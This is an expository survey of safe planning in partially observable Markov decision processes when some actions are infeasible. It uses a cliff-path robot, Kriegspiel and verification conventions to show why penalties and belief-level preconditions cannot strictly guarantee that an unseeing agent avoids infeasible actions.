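# Safe planning in partially observable Markov decision processes when some actions are infeasible

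## Planning with a hidden state: the basic model and a robot on a cliff path

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the true state of its surroundings. It receives only observations, such as sensor readings, that depend on the state. Researchers have applied the model to robot navigation, machine maintenance, spoken dialogue systems and the planning of medical treatment.

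In the standard model, the agent may choose any action at any step. In many real systems, however, whether an action is possible or harmless depends on the state, which the agent cannot see. A rover cannot pick up a rock where there is none, and a robot that drives forward at the edge of a drop destroys itself. Some researchers handle this by putting a heavy penalty on unwanted actions. The action-constrained POMDP (AC-POMDP) reveals the feasible actions to the agent before each choice, and a shield blocks every action that could lead out of a set of safe situations. These approaches all build on the ordinary POMDP, so this section starts there.

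### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP has the following parts:

- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- Ω, a finite set of observations
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to s′
- R(s, a), the immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1
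- b₀, a probability distribution over the initial state

At each step the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation. Because the observation comes after the action, the agent must choose its first action using only b₀. It aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. If the agent could see the state, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is far easier to solve.

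Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives two reasons why observations fail to identify the state: different states may produce the same observation, and observations may be noisy. In either case the agent needs a memory. Spaan illustrates this with two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. The rewarding action differs between the states. With r = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that follows a deterministic rule based only on its latest observation must repeat the same action forever, so its total is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing between the actions with equal probability at each step raises the expected total to 0. An agent that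 remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions, which gives a total of −1 + 9 = 8 even if its first guess is wrong.

A full record of past actions and observations would serve as memory, but the record grows without limit. The usual substitute is the belief b, which assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the agent is in s, given everything it has done and observed. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain, the belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about the past would help it to earn more. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

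b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to s′. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this probability by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in a row, numbered from west to east, with the goal in cell 3. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. It recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three cells look alike. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each and moves east. Before any observation, the predicted probabilities are:

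- cell 1: (0.1 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.067, from failed moves out of cells 1 and 2
- cell 2: 0.9/3 = 0.3, from a successful move out of cell 1
- cell 3: (0.9 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.333, from a success out of cell 2 or a failure out of cell 4
- cell 4: 0.9/3 = 0.3, from a robot that pushed against the east wall

The robot observes that it is not at the goal. The probability of cell 3 drops to zero, the other three probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing them by that sum gives the new belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east without reaching the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

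The support of a belief is the set of states with probability above zero. Here the support stays {1, 2, 4}. The probability of cell 4 keeps rising, but as long as the robot does not see the goal, it can't rule out cells 1 and 2, because any move may have failed. A state with probability 0.001 hardly matters to a planner that optimizes only averages, but a planner that must never make a fatal move has to account for it as fully as for any other state in the support.

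### The value of a belief

A policy maps each belief to an action. The value V(b) of a belief is the expected discounted reward that the best policy collects from b onwards, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(b) = max over a in A of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that follows from b after action a and observation o. The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second is the expected value of the beliefs that may come next. It may seem that the agent collects reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the belief gives the true probability of each state, provided that the agent computes it from a correct model. That proviso is a substantial one, and most of what follows depends on it.

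Beliefs form a continuous space, so V cannot be stored as a table of values, but it has a simple structure. A t-step plan specifies the first action and how to continue after each possible observation. If the plan's expected return from state s is α(s), its expected return from belief b is Σₛ α(s) b(s), which is linear in b. The vector of values α(s) is called the plan's alpha-vector. At each belief the agent picks the plan with the highest expected return, so the t-step value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions and is therefore piecewise linear and convex. With an infinite horizon, V may have infinitely many pieces, but a finite set of alpha-vectors can still approximate it to any desired accuracy.

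As an invented example, suppose there are two states and three plans, with alpha-vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6). If the agent is sure of the state, the plan specialised for that state earns 10. At the belief (0.5, 0.5), either specialised plan averages only 5, so the agent takes the cautious plan and gets 6. The cautious plan stays best until one state reaches probability 0.6. The value function is 10 at the two ends and flat at 6 in the middle, where the agent would gain 4 if it could learn the state without giving up any reward.

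### Two families of solver

Finding all the useful alpha-vectors is hard. One more step of look-ahead can turn n vectors into as many as |A| · n^|Ω|, where |A| and |Ω| are the numbers of actions and observations. With four actions and two observations, 4 vectors can become 64, then 16,384, then more than a billion. An exact solver can discard vectors that are not the best at any belief, but it must solve many linear programs to find them.

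Point-based solvers avoid the explosion by improving the value function only at a finite sample of beliefs. At each sampled belief, the solver performs a backup. For every action and observation, it finds the current alpha-vector with the highest value at the belief that would follow. It combines these into one new vector per action, adding the immediate reward, and keeps the vector with the highest value at the sampled belief. The set then never holds more vectors than there are sampled beliefs, and because each vector gives a value for every belief, the solution also extends to beliefs outside the sample. The solvers differ mainly in where they sample. PBVI (point-based value iteration; Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*) alternates rounds of backups with rounds of adding beliefs, most often by simulating actions from the old ones. Its error shrinks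 in proportion to the largest distance between a reachable belief and the nearest sampled one. HSVI2 (Smith and Simmons, 2005, *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*) maintains an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value, uses them to choose which beliefs to update, and stops when the gap at b₀ is small enough. SARSOP (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008, *SARSOP*) concentrates on the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. These are unknown in advance, so the algorithm improves its approximation of them as it runs.

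Monte Carlo tree search instead plans while the agent is acting. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, by Silver and Veness, introduced the standard algorithm, POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning). It builds a search tree whose nodes are histories, or sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation draws a start state from the current belief and runs forward through a simulator. Inside the tree, the algorithm picks the action with the highest average return so far plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. Beyond the tree, it follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. It then adds one node and updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation, and keeps only the matching branch. The belief is a collection of sampled states, which the algorithm updates by simulating the chosen action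 from them and keeping the resulting states whose simulated observation equals the real one. POMCP needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities, and Silver and Veness ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. With a correct belief, a finite horizon and a suitable bonus, its estimates converge to the optimal values.

The guarantees of both families concern expected return, so a policy can be very close to optimal and still include an action that would be fatal in an unlikely but possible state.

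### Preconditions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action from a formal description of a domain. Its standard way to rule out an action is to give it a precondition, a true-or-false condition on the state that must hold for the action to be allowed. Each action also has an effect. The textbook chapter *Classical Planning* gives the example of flying plane P1 from San Francisco to New York. The precondition is that P1 is a plane, both places are airports and P1 is in San Francisco. The effect is that P1 is in New York and no longer in San Francisco.

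The same device works when effects are random. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) defines a language for planning problems with chance outcomes. In this language, an action is applicable only in states where its precondition holds, and applying it anywhere else is an error. This differs from an action that is allowed in every state but does nothing useful in some of them. In one of the paper's examples, dunking a package in a toilet defuses a bomb if the package contains one. The action has no precondition, so the agent may dunk either package, and whether the package contains a bomb affects only the result.

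The feasible set A(s) of a state s is the set of actions whose preconditions hold in s. A planner that sees the state can check each precondition and choose from A(s). An agent that can't see the full state can sometimes do the same. Silver and Veness also tested POMCP on the game Battleship, where the rules forbid firing twice at the same cell. The ships' positions are hidden, but the agent knows where it has already fired, so it always knows which shots are legal. The hard case is when a precondition depends on the hidden part of the state.

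### The robot on the cliff path

Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling action feasibility in POMDPs with boolean-valued preconditions*, give a compact example of the hard case. A coast guard robot moves along a cliff. It has four actions, north, south, east and west, and must reach a goal cell while being certain not to fall. The example adapts Hallway, a standard navigation benchmark, by replacing the surrounding walls with drops. Three cells are enough to show the difficulty:

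| Cell | Feasible actions A(s) | Actions that lead over the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | north, west, south |
| 2 | east, west | north, south |
| 3 | east, west, south | north |

In the corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot that pushed against the end wall stayed where it was and lost only a step. They even count a collision as a source of information, since the robot can learn from it that it has entered a dead end. The cliff path has drops instead of walls, so a robot that tried to learn its position this way could fall.

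Suppose the robot believes it is in cell 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/3 each. East is feasible in all three cells and north in none. West is feasible with probability 2/3, and south with probability 1/3. The Bellman equation does not account for feasibility, so it maximizes over all four actions in A, including north. Replacing A with A(s) would exclude the infeasible actions, but the robot does not know s. Preconditions apply to states, while the robot has to decide based on a belief. The precondition of south, for example, holds in cell 3 and fails in cells 1 and 2, so it is neither true nor false of the robot's belief. The robot therefore needs a rule for which actions it may consider at a given belief.

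## What it means for an action to be infeasible in a state the agent cannot see

The feasible set A(s) contains the actions whose preconditions hold in state s. Researchers in formal verification, the field that checks mathematically whether a system meets a specification, instead leave the transition function T undefined for some state-action pairs. A(s) then contains the actions for which T is defined in s. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, give the example of opening a door, which an agent can do only when it is at a door. Under either definition, A(s) shows only whether an action is feasible, not why.

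### Four reasons to avoid an action

The reason matters, and authors often run several together. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues start from a robot that could fall off a cliff. In the problems on which they test their planner, however, an agent may not move towards a wall, pick up a rock where there is none, or use an active radar while a target is close to the base. They treat all of these as infeasible and count any run that contains one as a failure. The four cases differ in what the world does when the agent goes ahead:

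| The action | Example | What happens if the agent tries | Can a large enough reward justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot be executed | picking up a rock where there is none | nothing, or an error | no, since the action never takes place |
| damages the agent | driving over the edge | the robot moves, and falls | only if the designer accepts some risk of loss |
| is forbidden | using the radar near the base | the radar works normally | no, unless the rule allows exceptions |
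| is merely costly | pushing against a wall | the robot loses a step | yes |

The cliff robot's motors can drive it north from any cell, but north is missing from A(1) because a modeller decided that a fall should rule the action out. No such decision is needed for the absent rock. A forbidden action differs from both because the agent may get no sign that it broke a rule. A radar that should have stayed off may work normally, for example, so the agent can't learn the rule by trial and error unless someone reports the violation.

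An action that is merely penalized belongs in A(s). Planning in an ordinary POMDP already weighs the penalty against the action's benefits, and removing the action may lower the best expected return but can't raise it. For example, a robot that is forbidden to touch walls can't find out where it is by bumping into one.

### What happens when the agent tries anyway

An agent that can't see the state may attempt an infeasible action by mistake, so the modeller has to specify what happens when it does. The model can leave this undefined if the agent sees the state, because the agent then never attempts an infeasible action.

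The mildest way to model an infeasible action is to let it leave the state unchanged. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for household robots that must find and move objects, some of them hidden in closed drawers. Its model replaces any infeasible action, such as opening a drawer that is already open, with a null action that leaves the kitchen as it was and incurs a penalty of 100. By comparison, an ordinary manipulation incurs a penalty of 5, driving incurs at most 27, and completing a subgoal earns 200. The penalty of 100 steers the planner away from infeasible actions even though they do no damage, so the model in effect treats an action that cannot be executed as one that can be taken at a penalty.

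A failed attempt can also be informative. Kriegspiel, a chess variant from 1899, is built around this. Each player sees only their own pieces, while an umpire sees the whole board. If a player attempts a move that an unseen piece blocks, the umpire answers "No" and the player tries another. Suppose a player's belief b covers the possible positions s of the hidden pieces. When the umpire rejects move a, Bayes' rule gives

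b′(s) = b(s) / P(a is infeasible) if a is not in A(s), and b′(s) = 0 otherwise,

where P(a is infeasible) is the sum of b(s) over all positions in which a is illegal. The rejection removes every position in which the move would have been legal.

In a Kriegspiel problem that Jacques Rotenberg composed in 1976, White must give checkmate within eight moves wherever Black's hidden bishop stands. White begins by attempting a rook move. If the umpire rejects it as illegal, White loses nothing and learns that the bishop is on one of three squares, and can then mate at once with the knight. Some legal moves, however, can turn the win into a draw. For example, if the rook moves to a corner square and happens to capture the bishop there, Black has no legal move left and the game is drawn.

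Even in Kriegspiel, a player who tries a move to find out whether it is legal must keep it if it is. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) points out that gathering information is therefore entangled with positioning the pieces.

In other games, a failed attempt can use up the player's turn. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see their opponent's marks and may try to play on an occupied square. According to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the player then chooses another square under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. In Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a failed attempt can turn into a different action. According to *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2024), a rook, bishop or queen that runs into an unseen enemy piece captures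 it and stops there, while other illegal moves become a pass. The player then learns whether the chosen move succeeded.

On the cliff path, a failed attempt destroys the robot. Suppose the robot considers itself equally likely to be in any of the three cells and tries to go south, which is feasible only in cell 3. If there were walls instead of drops, the robot would learn from a failure that it is in cell 1 or 2, with probability 1/2 each, and could plan its next actions using this better belief. With drops, it falls with probability 2/3. The failure is just as informative, but the robot has no later decisions in which to use the information.

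The same move can be infeasible in one game and legal but disastrous in another. In Kriegspiel, the umpire rejects a king's move into check, and the player tries something else. In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) lists moving into check as legal, though it loses the game immediately. A player who explores by trial and error would therefore do well in Kriegspiel but badly in Fog of War chess.

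### What a policy can obey

If attempting an infeasible action is dangerous, the agent needs a policy that never chooses one. Whether such a policy exists depends on what the agent knows when it chooses.

Let h be the agent's history, meaning the initial belief and all actions and observations so far, and let b_h be the resulting belief. A policy π gives each action a a probability π(a | h), which covers every possible policy, including those with memory and those that randomise. The policy has access to the state only through h. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) states that every action in a standard POMDP is independent of the current state given the history. The probability, given h, that the state is s and the agent chooses a is therefore b_h(s) · π(a | h).

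Take any history h that can occur before the agent has made an infeasible choice. The probability that its next choice is infeasible is

Σₛ b_h(s) · [ sum of π(a | h) over all actions a that are not in A(s) ]

None of the terms is negative, so the total is zero only if every term is zero. Whenever the belief gives state s a positive probability and the policy gives action a a positive probability, a must therefore be in A(s). In other words, every action that the policy might choose has to lie in the intersection

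⋂ A(s), taken over all states s in the support of b_h

Conversely, if the policy takes only actions in this intersection at every history, every term is zero and the agent never takes an infeasible action. So a policy is certain to obey the rule if and only if it takes only actions that are feasible in every state the agent considers possible.

An agent that saw the state s could use any action in A(s). If all states in the support have the same feasible set, the intersection of these sets equals A(s) for each of them, and the agent loses no feasible action by not knowing the state. If the sets differ, in at least one of the possible states the agent must give up an action that it could have taken safely there.

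For a belief spread over cells 1, 2 and 3, the intersection of {east}, {east, west} and {east, west, south} is {east}. West is excluded even if cell 1 is very unlikely, because the proof uses only the belief's support, the set of cells with nonzero probability. A robot in cell 3 could safely go west or south, but any policy that allowed this would also put at risk a robot in cell 1 with the same history.

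The intersection can also be empty. Suppose the path had a fourth cell at its far end, where only west is feasible, and the robot believed that it was in cell 1 or cell 4 with probability ½ each. North and south are fatal in both cells, east is fatal in cell 4, and west is fatal in cell 1. If the robot chooses east with probability p and west with probability 1 − p, it falls with probability ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½ for any p. No safe policy exists, so better optimization would not help. Adding a "wait" action would make the intersection non-empty, but the robot would then have to wait forever unless new observations distinguished the two cells.

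Information that arrives before the agent chooses an action can help by removing states from the belief's support. The actions known to be feasible are those feasible in every state in the support, so removing states can enlarge this set but never shrink it. In the AC-POMDP, this information is a feasibility report, which leaves only states with the same feasible set.

### The same requirement in games and in verification

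Game theorists build the requirement into their definitions. An extensive-form game is a tree whose nodes are the points at which a player moves. An information set groups the nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games*, by Leyton-Brown and Wright, defines information sets so that all nodes in a set belong to the same player and offer the same actions. A pure strategy picks one action for each information set, so if the nodes offered different actions, it could pick one that was unavailable at the player's actual node.

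Players must have some way to learn which actions are legal. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, write that each active player learns this "either by deduction or by being explicitly told". In Fog of War chess, also known as dark chess, deduction is enough. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) notes that a player always knows her exact set of legal moves because she sees the squares to which her pieces can move. This knowledge can reveal part of the hidden position. If a pawn cannot advance, the player knows that something is in front of it, though not necessarily what.

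Kriegspiel meets the requirement if its actions are defined as attempted moves. Players often don't know which moves are legal, but they can attempt the same moves at every node of an information set, and only the umpire's answer differs. The hidden state then affects what an action does, rather than whether it is available. Tang and colleagues' null action does the same in a POMDP. A modeller can always make this change, provided that every attempt has a defined result. On the cliff path, all four actions would be available in every cell, and some would send the robot over the edge. The model would then satisfy the requirement without preventing the robot from falling.

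In verification, the requirement takes the form of a convention about observations. A POMDP there usually has a function obs that gives each state exactly one observation. Junges and colleagues assume, "to ease the presentation", that two states with the same observation have the same enabled actions, their term for the feasible set:

obs(s) = obs(s′) implies A(s) = A(s′)

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024) adopts the same rule and can therefore write A(z) for the actions available after observation z. The rule guarantees what the proof requires, because once the agent has observed z, every state in the support of its belief has observation z and therefore the feasible set A(z), so the intersection of these sets is also A(z). Junges and colleagues also assume that all possible initial states share one observation. This covers the agent's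 first choice, which in the basic model of the previous section it has to make before observing anything.

### What the convention leaves out

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) defends the convention by arguing that available actions are not hidden, so an agent could tell states with different actions apart, and such states should not have the same observation. *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) gives the same reason. LaValle (2020), in *11.1.2 Defining the History Information Space*, instead gives every state the same actions by default. He finds it strange to let the available actions depend on an unknown state, because the agent could then infer something about the state from the actions it has.

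The argument for the convention is sound if the agent sees a list of its options, as a player does when a program greys out illegal moves. But a robot in fog at the edge of a drop has no such list. Which actions are feasible depends on the terrain, so the robot needs a sensor to detect them. The convention assumes that this sensor exists, never errs, carries no penalty for use and reports before each choice.

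This is a strong assumption on the cliff path. Cells 1, 2 and 3 each have a different feasible set, so the convention requires a different observation in each, and a robot that knows it is in one of these cells would always know which one. The model would then exclude the hard case, in which the robot can't tell which of these cells it is in, even though that can still happen in the world.

The problem also arises with noisy sensors. Suppose a position sensor usually reports the right cell but sometimes reports cell 3 when the robot is in cell 1. A standard way to represent this noise in a model with one observation per state is to include the latest reading in the state. The states "cell 1, reading 3" and "cell 3, reading 3" then have the same observation but different feasible sets, which the convention rules out.

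A modeller can make any POMDP satisfy the convention by adding A(s) to the observation of s, but this changes the problem. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 or cell 3 with probability 1/2 each, has one move left, and earns 10 for going south from cell 3 and nothing for any other move. If it must not fall and can't observe its feasible set, it can only go east, and it earns 0. If it observes its feasible set first, it goes south whenever it is in cell 3 and earns 5 on average. Without a working detector, the robot can't achieve this gain, because the computed policy relies on information it will never receive.

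The work of Junges and colleagues does not have this problem, because it specifies danger separately, as a set of states to avoid. They look for policies that reach a goal with probability one and never enter those states. A modeller who follows them can enable all four moves in every cell of the cliff path and make the bottom of the cliff a state to avoid. All cells then have the same enabled actions, so the convention holds without revealing anything to the robot, and the solver has to compute which moves are safe. If a modeller instead uses "enabled" to mean "safe", the convention gives the agent perfect knowledge of the danger.

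### When feasibility depends only on what the agent sees

In some problems, such as Battleship, the agent knows its feasible set even though much of the state is hidden. If the state consists of an observed part x and a hidden part y, and the preconditions depend only on x, then the feasible set A(s) also depends only on x. Every state in the support has the same x and therefore the same feasible set, which the agent can compute without an extra sensor.

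In *Adaptive Informative Path Planning with Multimodal Sensing* (Choudhury, Gruver and Kochenderfer, 2020), an agent with limited energy travels between locations, for example to look for survivors after a disaster, and must end at a given goal. It doesn't know what it will find at each location, but it knows its position, the places it has visited and how much energy it has left. Moving and using a sensor both consume known amounts of energy. Choudhury et al. call a state feasible if the agent has more energy left than the shortest path to the goal requires, and an action feasible if it can lead only to another feasible state. The planner computes the shortest paths between all pairs of locations once and then looks them up.

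Suppose the agent has 10 units of energy left and needs 4 to reach the goal. Moving to a location from which the goal takes 6 units to reach is feasible if the move uses 3 units, because 7 are left. If the move uses 5 units, only 5 are left, so it is infeasible. Using a sensor that takes 7 units is also infeasible, because the agent would have 3 units left and still need 4. The agent can do this arithmetic without knowing where any survivor is. Choudhury and colleagues remove the infeasible actions from the search tree of POMCP, the Monte Carlo planner, which leaves more planning time for the feasible ones.

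The method requires knowing how much energy each move takes. If a road were sometimes muddy and mud took more energy to cross, whether a move was feasible would depend on the road's hidden condition. To be certain of reaching the goal, the agent would have to allow enough energy to cross mud wherever mud was possible, which again means taking only actions that are feasible in every state it cannot rule out.

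## Two simple substitutes: penalties and preconditions on beliefs

A modeller can try to keep a planner away from infeasible actions within an ordinary POMDP. One way is to let the agent choose any action but penalize infeasible ones heavily. Another is to turn the precondition into a condition on the belief, which the planner can check before each choice. Neither gives the agent new information, so, as the previous section showed, each can guarantee feasibility only by restricting the policy to actions that are feasible in every state in the belief's support.

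### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that, at the current belief, an action is infeasible with probability p. If it turns out to be feasible, it earns D more than the best alternative that is certain to be feasible. If it turns out to be infeasible, the agent ends up C worse off than with that alternative. C consists mainly of the penalty, but it also includes any later reward that the failure costs the agent. The action's expected advantage is

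(1 − p)D − pC

so an optimal planner avoids it only if

C > D(1 − p)/p

For D = 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Probability p that the action is infeasible | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 499.5 |

When p is small, the threshold is close to D/p, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A fixed penalty fails at every belief where p is above zero but below D/(C + D), so no finite penalty works for every belief.

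An ordinary noisy sensor can produce such beliefs. Suppose the cliff robot is in cell 1 or cell 3 with probability 1/2 each, and going south gains 0.5 if it is in cell 3. A position sensor reports the right cell with probability 0.9 and the other cell otherwise. Before its last move, the robot takes n readings that all report cell 3. Each reading multiplies the odds of cell 3 by 9, so the penalty must exceed 0.5 × 9ⁿ to keep the robot from going south. After two readings this threshold is 40.5, and a penalty of 50 is enough. After three it is 364.5, so with the same penalty the robot goes south, and it falls in one such case out of 730. Better information makes the robot safer on average but raises the penalty needed for a strict ban.

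With a fixed starting belief and a fixed number of steps, the robot can reach only finitely many beliefs. If a safe policy exists, some finite penalty then enforces the ban, but it may have to be very large. After ten readings in favour of cell 3, the penalty must exceed about 1.7 billion to deter a move that gains half a point.

Choosing the penalty is also circular. D is a difference between expected returns, which the solver has yet to compute. As Carvalho Chanel and colleagues point out, the modeller would have to solve the problem first to set the penalty. The modeller can replace D with the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns, but p is still unknown because it depends on the beliefs that the agent will reach.

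The same dependence on 1/p appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) derives a penalty coefficient that guarantees the agent's probability of exceeding a cost limit is at most α. The coefficient is inversely proportional to α, so reducing the tolerated probability from 1% to 0.1% requires a coefficient ten times as large, and for α = 0 the formula gives no finite value.

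### Large penalties in practice

Carvalho Chanel and colleagues tried a penalty of 50 in the cliff example. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for safe moves, and the discount factor was 0.9. The robot still executed infeasible actions 139 times in 500 simulated runs.

The threshold alone probably does not explain the 139 violations. If the robot can earn the reward of 1 only once, D is at most 1, so under an optimal policy it would choose a possibly infeasible move over a safe one only when p was below about 1/51, or 2%. At that rate, 139 violations would take about 7,000 risky choices, or 14 in every run, which is a lot for such a small map. More likely, the robot sometimes had no safe alternative. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues note that a uniform initial belief, the usual choice, leaves no way to rule out an unsafe first move. A penalty can then only steer the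 robot towards the least risky move. The solver may also have returned a poor policy, since point-based solvers are approximate. Carvalho Chanel and colleagues do not break the violations down by cause. The result shows that a penalty of 50 did not prevent infeasible actions, but not whether a larger one would have.

Undurti and How (2010), in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*, studied a different problem, in which a team of human and robot first responders operates in a city. They similarly found that large penalties did not lead to good solutions, even in a relatively simple planning problem, and proposed an algorithm that checks the constraints explicitly instead.

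A penalty can go wrong by being too large as well as too small, and sometimes no size is right. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, who credit Undurti and How with the first such cases, describe a choice among three actions. The designer accepts a probability of failure of up to 0.004 times the expected reward. With a penalty below 125, the planner takes an action that breaks this limit. Above 125, it switches to the most cautious action. It never takes the one in between, which earns the most of those that respect the limit. These invented figures follow the same pattern:

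| Route | Expected reward | Probability of failure | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | 5 | 0 | 0.02 |
| middle | 8 | 0.03 | 0.032 |
| bold | 15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The middle route is the best one allowed. With a penalty of M for failure, it beats the cautious route only if 8 − 0.03M > 5, so M must be below 100. It beats the bold route only if 8 − 0.03M > 15 − 0.08M, so M must be above 140. No M satisfies both conditions. A modeller who raises the penalty until the planner stops breaking the limit will therefore end up with the cautious route, which earns 3 points less than the limit allows.

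Large penalties also make learning harder. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalty functions, such as quadratic ones, typically enforce the original constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients can make the learner's gradient estimates noisier and its behaviour too conservative.

### When a penalty is enough

The case for penalties is much stronger if the agent sees the state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty always suffices when the state is known and each action has one certain outcome. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They assume that rewards are bounded and that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps. A large enough penalty then makes leaving the kernel less attractive than staying, so an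 optimal agent never leaves. The resulting policy is also the best of all safe policies, and raising the penalty further does no harm.

The penalty this proof requires grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ, because the agent discounts a failure T steps ahead. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 1 for an immediate failure, 8.2 for one that takes 20 steps and 194 for one that takes 50. On the cliff path, failure is immediate. If a fall ends the run and only the goal earns a reward, a robot that sees which cell it is in gains nothing by stepping over the edge, so it needs no penalty.

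This guarantee no longer holds when the robot can't see which cell it is in. The robot then compares beliefs instead of states, and a belief that assigns probability 0.001 to a fatal cell can still look better than the safe alternative. The guarantee also fails if the designer allows some risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the risk limit takes a risky action with probability 0.1. This policy is optimal for the penalized problem only when the penalty is 10, and at that penalty the risky and safe actions have the same value, so always or never taking the risky action is also optimal.

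One theorem appears to extend the guarantee to hidden states. In *Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Koval, Hsu and colleagues (2016) consider a robot arm with touch sensors on its fingers. The arm pushes an object across a cluttered table into a goal region next to its hand. The state consists of the arm's configuration (the positions of its joints), which the robot observes, and the object's position and orientation, which it does not. Each step outside the goal region gives a reward of −1. Some arm motions are infeasible because the arm can't reach far enough or would hit an obstacle. In the model, an infeasible motion leads to a state that the robot can never leave, where it receives −1 at every step.

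An infeasible motion therefore gives a total of −1/(1 − γ), the lowest total possible. Koval and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never executes an infeasible action at a belief whose optimal value is above this number. If it did, its value at that belief would be exactly −1/(1 − γ), which contradicts the optimal value being higher. The optimal value is always above this number if the robot has some chance of reaching the goal and every configuration it can reach has at least one feasible action. Making all motions reversible is a simple way to meet the second requirement.

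This proof works only if the action is infeasible in every state in the belief's support. Otherwise, the action's value is an average over states where it fails and states where it succeeds, which can be well above −1/(1 − γ). Koval and colleagues meet the requirement because the robot observes its own configuration, and the feasibility of a motion depends on nothing hidden. The probability p is therefore always 0 or 1. At p = 1 the threshold D(1 − p)/p is zero, so a penalty no larger than the ordinary step cost is enough.

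The theorem would not keep the robot from falling on the cliff path. Suppose γ = 0.9, each step before the goal gives −1, and a fall gives −1 forever, for a total of −10. The robot is in cell 1 with probability 0.1 and in cell 3 with probability 0.9. Going south from cell 3 reaches the goal in one step, while a safe detour takes three steps from either cell. The detour is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, and going south is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. The optimal value is far above −10, as the theorem requires, but a robot that chooses south over the detour because its value is higher falls with probability 0.1.

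The arm also faces a hidden hazard of this kind. The model assumes that the object touches only the hand. If the object touches another part of the arm or an obstacle, the model enters the same state of endless −1 rewards. Whether this happens depends on where the object is, which the robot does not know. An optimal policy may therefore risk such a contact if it is unlikely enough, and the theorem does not rule this out.

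### Risks that a designer would accept

A defender of penalties can reply that a planner taking a small risk is correctly optimizing the rewards it was given. Suppose that losing the robot is 500 times as bad as one unit of reward is good, and that going south gains 0.5 but is fatal with probability 0.0005. The expected gain is almost 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.25, so refusing to go would be a mistake by the owner's own figures. Banning every action with p > 0 amounts to giving the robot infinite value, and few owners would be willing to act on that valuation.

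Ayton and Williams agree that designers accept more risk for more reward. They imagine an underwater vehicle that collects samples in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa. A low fixed limit on the probability of failure would keep the vehicle away from obstacles even if the most interesting samples lay next to them, but a high one would let it approach obstacles for samples that were barely better. They conclude that the limit should rise with the expected reward, but they enforce it as a constraint rather than through a penalty.

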